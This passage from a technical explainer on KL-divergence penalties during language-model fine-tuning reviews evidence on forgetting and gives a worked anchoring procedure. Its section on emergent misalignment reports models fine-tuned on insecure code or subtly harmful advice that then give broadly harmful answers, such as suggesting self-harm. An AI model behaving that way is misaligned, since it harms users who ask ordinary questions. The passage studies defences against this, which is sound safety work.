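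Later work supports the association between KL and forgetting. In *GFT* (2026), supervised fine-tuning of a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model produced both the largest KL and the most forgetting, while GRPO produced little of either. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that safety and helpfulness scores fell as the KL from the original model grew, though larger models lost less. Most of those runs stayed below 0.3 nats per token, or 150 nats over a 500-token response. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), which studies a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, suggests that output KL alone does not fully predict forgetting and that damage to internal circuits may help explain it.

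### Whether the penalty prevents forgetting

A correlation between KL and forgetting does not establish that adding a KL term would help. Strong training can both raise the KL and damage other abilities, and a penalty could reduce the KL without protecting those abilities. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, removing the penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting, except for the Llama models trained to follow instructions. But GRPO stayed fairly close to its reference with or without the penalty, so this is weak evidence about supervised fine-tuning, where the drift is much larger.

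Riemer and colleagues tested the penalty there directly. They added reverse KL on the new task's prompts and trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 on five tasks, with seven random seeds for each. They also tried replay, which mixes in ordinary text from the web, with one passage for each new example. These are the averages over all sizes, in points:

| β | Forgetting | Gain on the new task | Forgetting with replay | Gain with replay |
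|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

In this setting, the penalty reduces forgetting, and not only because the models learn less. At β = 0.001, the models learned at least as much as without a penalty and forgot about half as much. At β = 0.01, forgetting fell by 92% and the gain on the new task by 28%. Adding replay at β = 0.001 cut forgetting by more than 80% without reducing performance on the new task.

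The gain is a crude measure because it is the increase in a text-similarity score that started at about 81. The models may have learned mainly a style rather than a skill, and the same penalty might reduce learning more on a task that requires new knowledge. Riemer and colleagues also used a single learning rate, so the table does not compare the penalty with a lower learning rate. Chen and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model scored lower on the new task, even after more passes over the data.

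Changing the training data is another option. Chen and colleagues had the model generate new responses at the start of each pass and trained it on the correct ones. The model matched the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning with little or no forgetting. Generating all the responses from the initial model was not enough. Unlike a KL anchor, this method needs a way to check answers.

When forward and reverse KL differ in how much the model forgets, the cause may be their targets rather than the direction of the divergence. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes a comparison in which the forward-KL objective fits only the new data, while the reverse-KL objective fits a mixture that includes the old behaviour. Forward KL can also have such a target, since the forward anchor described above fits a mixture of the data and the reference.

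*Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) replaces the fixed reference with a target that moves during training. This limits the KL divergence in each iteration but not necessarily the total change, as is also true of resetting the reference in reinforcement learning.

### Emergent misalignment

Besides causing forgetting, narrow training can produce new and harmful behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting self-harm when asked an everyday lifestyle question. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehaviour caused by training on a narrow harmful task.

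In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared a KL penalty with other defences that a company could build into a fine-tuning service. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. Ideally, a defence would let the model learn the narrow task, even an undesirable one, without affecting its answers to general questions.

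Their KL term used the training data itself, with β = 0.1. A second defence, which they call on-policy interleaving, added 5% more examples, consisting of harmless general prompts and the original model's answers to them. This is the sampled forward-KL anchor from earlier in the section, so the two defences come close to a test of which prompts to use. Averaged over the four datasets, the percentages for the 7-billion-parameter model are:

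| Training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Misaligned answers on the narrow task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| No defence | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| KL on the training data | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| Original model's answers to general prompts | 1.9 | 14.5 | 36.6 |

Both defences removed about 90% of the broad misalignment. The KL penalty on the training data also blocked about half of the narrow learning, while the defence using general prompts did not reduce it, as expected from the two-parameter model. But the penalty on the training data preserved coherence much better. The defence using general prompts was less effective in the 32-billion-parameter model, where 11.4% of general answers were misaligned after the medical training, compared with 2.5% with the penalty on the training data and 35.4% with no defence. The two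 defences also differ in direction and strength, and each figure comes from a single run.

No value of β suited every dataset. At β = 0.03, the 7-billion-parameter model learned to write insecure code almost as often as without the penalty, while misaligned general answers fell from 4.0% to 0.5%. On legal advice, the same β reduced such answers only from 25.3% to 18.4%. Raising β to 0.3 nearly eliminated them but also prevented the model from learning the legal task.

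The KL penalty's effect on harmless tasks varied even more. Kaczér and colleagues built an arithmetic task that swaps the operators' meanings, so that "+" might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the altered versions. With the penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%, the same as before training. But on questions in Faroese, the model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it.

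The arithmetic result is stronger than the formula for a single prefix predicts. Even if the reference gives the right token a probability of one in a thousand, β = 0.1 should allow the model to reach 97% under reverse KL. The difference might come from how the program averages the two terms, or from a training run too short to reach the optimum. The test is worth repeating with the KL term on general prompts, where it would not directly oppose the new rules of arithmetic.

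In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a 2025 research update, Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models to give bad medical advice while using a KL term to penalise changes in other domains. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but not misaligned answers to general questions. So a model can represent the narrow behaviour, but ordinary training doesn't produce it.

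The later conference paper, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, finds that the general solution is more stable and more efficient than the narrow one. The two-parameter model has the same property, since the unanchored solution (2, 2) is 2.8 from the start and the confined solution (4, 0) is 4 from it. According to Kaczér and colleagues, the later paper also found the defence fragile, because a little further training without the penalty makes the misalignment general again. An anchor therefore has to stay in place during any later fine-tuning on the same data.

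*Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, compared seven ways to prevent this kind of spread when only a little alignment data is available. A KL penalty on the alignment data did better than more sophisticated methods, and merely mixing that data into the training set was not enough. Kaczér and colleagues instead preferred mixing in examples, chosen because misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than an aligned model did. But they applied their KL penalty to the harmful training data, so the two results do not directly conflict. Both are compatible with applying the KL term to prompts whose answers should stay the same.

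Response length can distort measurements of emergent misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately. But most of this effect came from differences in response length and disappeared once the lengths matched. A defence that adds short, harmless answers could look effective for the same reason.

### A worked procedure

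Suppose a bank wants to fine-tune an assistant on 5,000 customer conversations without changing its general abilities or its refusals.

1. List what must stay the same, and collect prompts for each item. Here that might be 1,000 general questions, 500 coding and mathematics problems and 500 harmful requests, plus harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Leave out any prompt where the new behaviour should apply, such as questions about the bank's accounts.

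2. Set aside a test portion before training, and make some of it different in kind. If the anchor prompts include fraud and weapons, keep requests about self-harm only for the test. Otherwise the test will show whether the anchor works on familiar subjects but not whether it generalises.

3. Have the original model answer the anchor prompts, and store the responses. Check them first, because the anchor will preserve its mistakes too. Keep their lengths similar to those of the new examples where possible.

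4. Train once without an anchor. This shows how much there is to lose, and whether the bank needs an anchor at all.

5. Add the KL term on the anchor prompts, leaving it off the new examples at first:

```
task  = mean over new response tokens of -log P(token | prefix)
drift = mean over anchor response tokens of KL(P || Q)   # full vocabulary
loss  = task + beta * drift
```

6. Try β at 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, with both terms averaged per token. Choose the smallest value that keeps every protected behaviour within a limit set in advance. If the limit were two points of forgetting, the averages from Riemer and colleagues without replay would select 0.01, and a further run at 0.003 might recover some of the lost learning.

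7. Compare the result with a run at a lower learning rate that reaches the same score on the new task. If that run preserves as much, the anchor is unnecessary.

8. Test the chosen model on the held-out prompts by sampling full responses. With 500 harmful requests and a refusal rate of 95%, the standard error is about one percentage point, so a fall of one point means little. Report refusals, coherence and general ability separately, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) does, since a broken model can look safe by producing nonsense. That benchmark also pairs each harmful training set with a matched harmless one, which helps to separate the effect of the content from that of fine-tuning in general.

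9. Before customers or other teams fine-tune the model further, run a short version of that training without the anchor and repeat the tests.

The two KL values help to diagnose a failure. If the KL is low on the anchor prompts but high on the held-out ones, the anchor set is too narrow, and adding prompts will help more than raising β. If it is low on both and a behaviour has still changed, the KL may be high on only a few prompts or a few early tokens, too few to raise the average much, and the developer should inspect these individually. If the model cannot learn the new task even at a small β, some anchor prompts probably resemble the new examples too closely.
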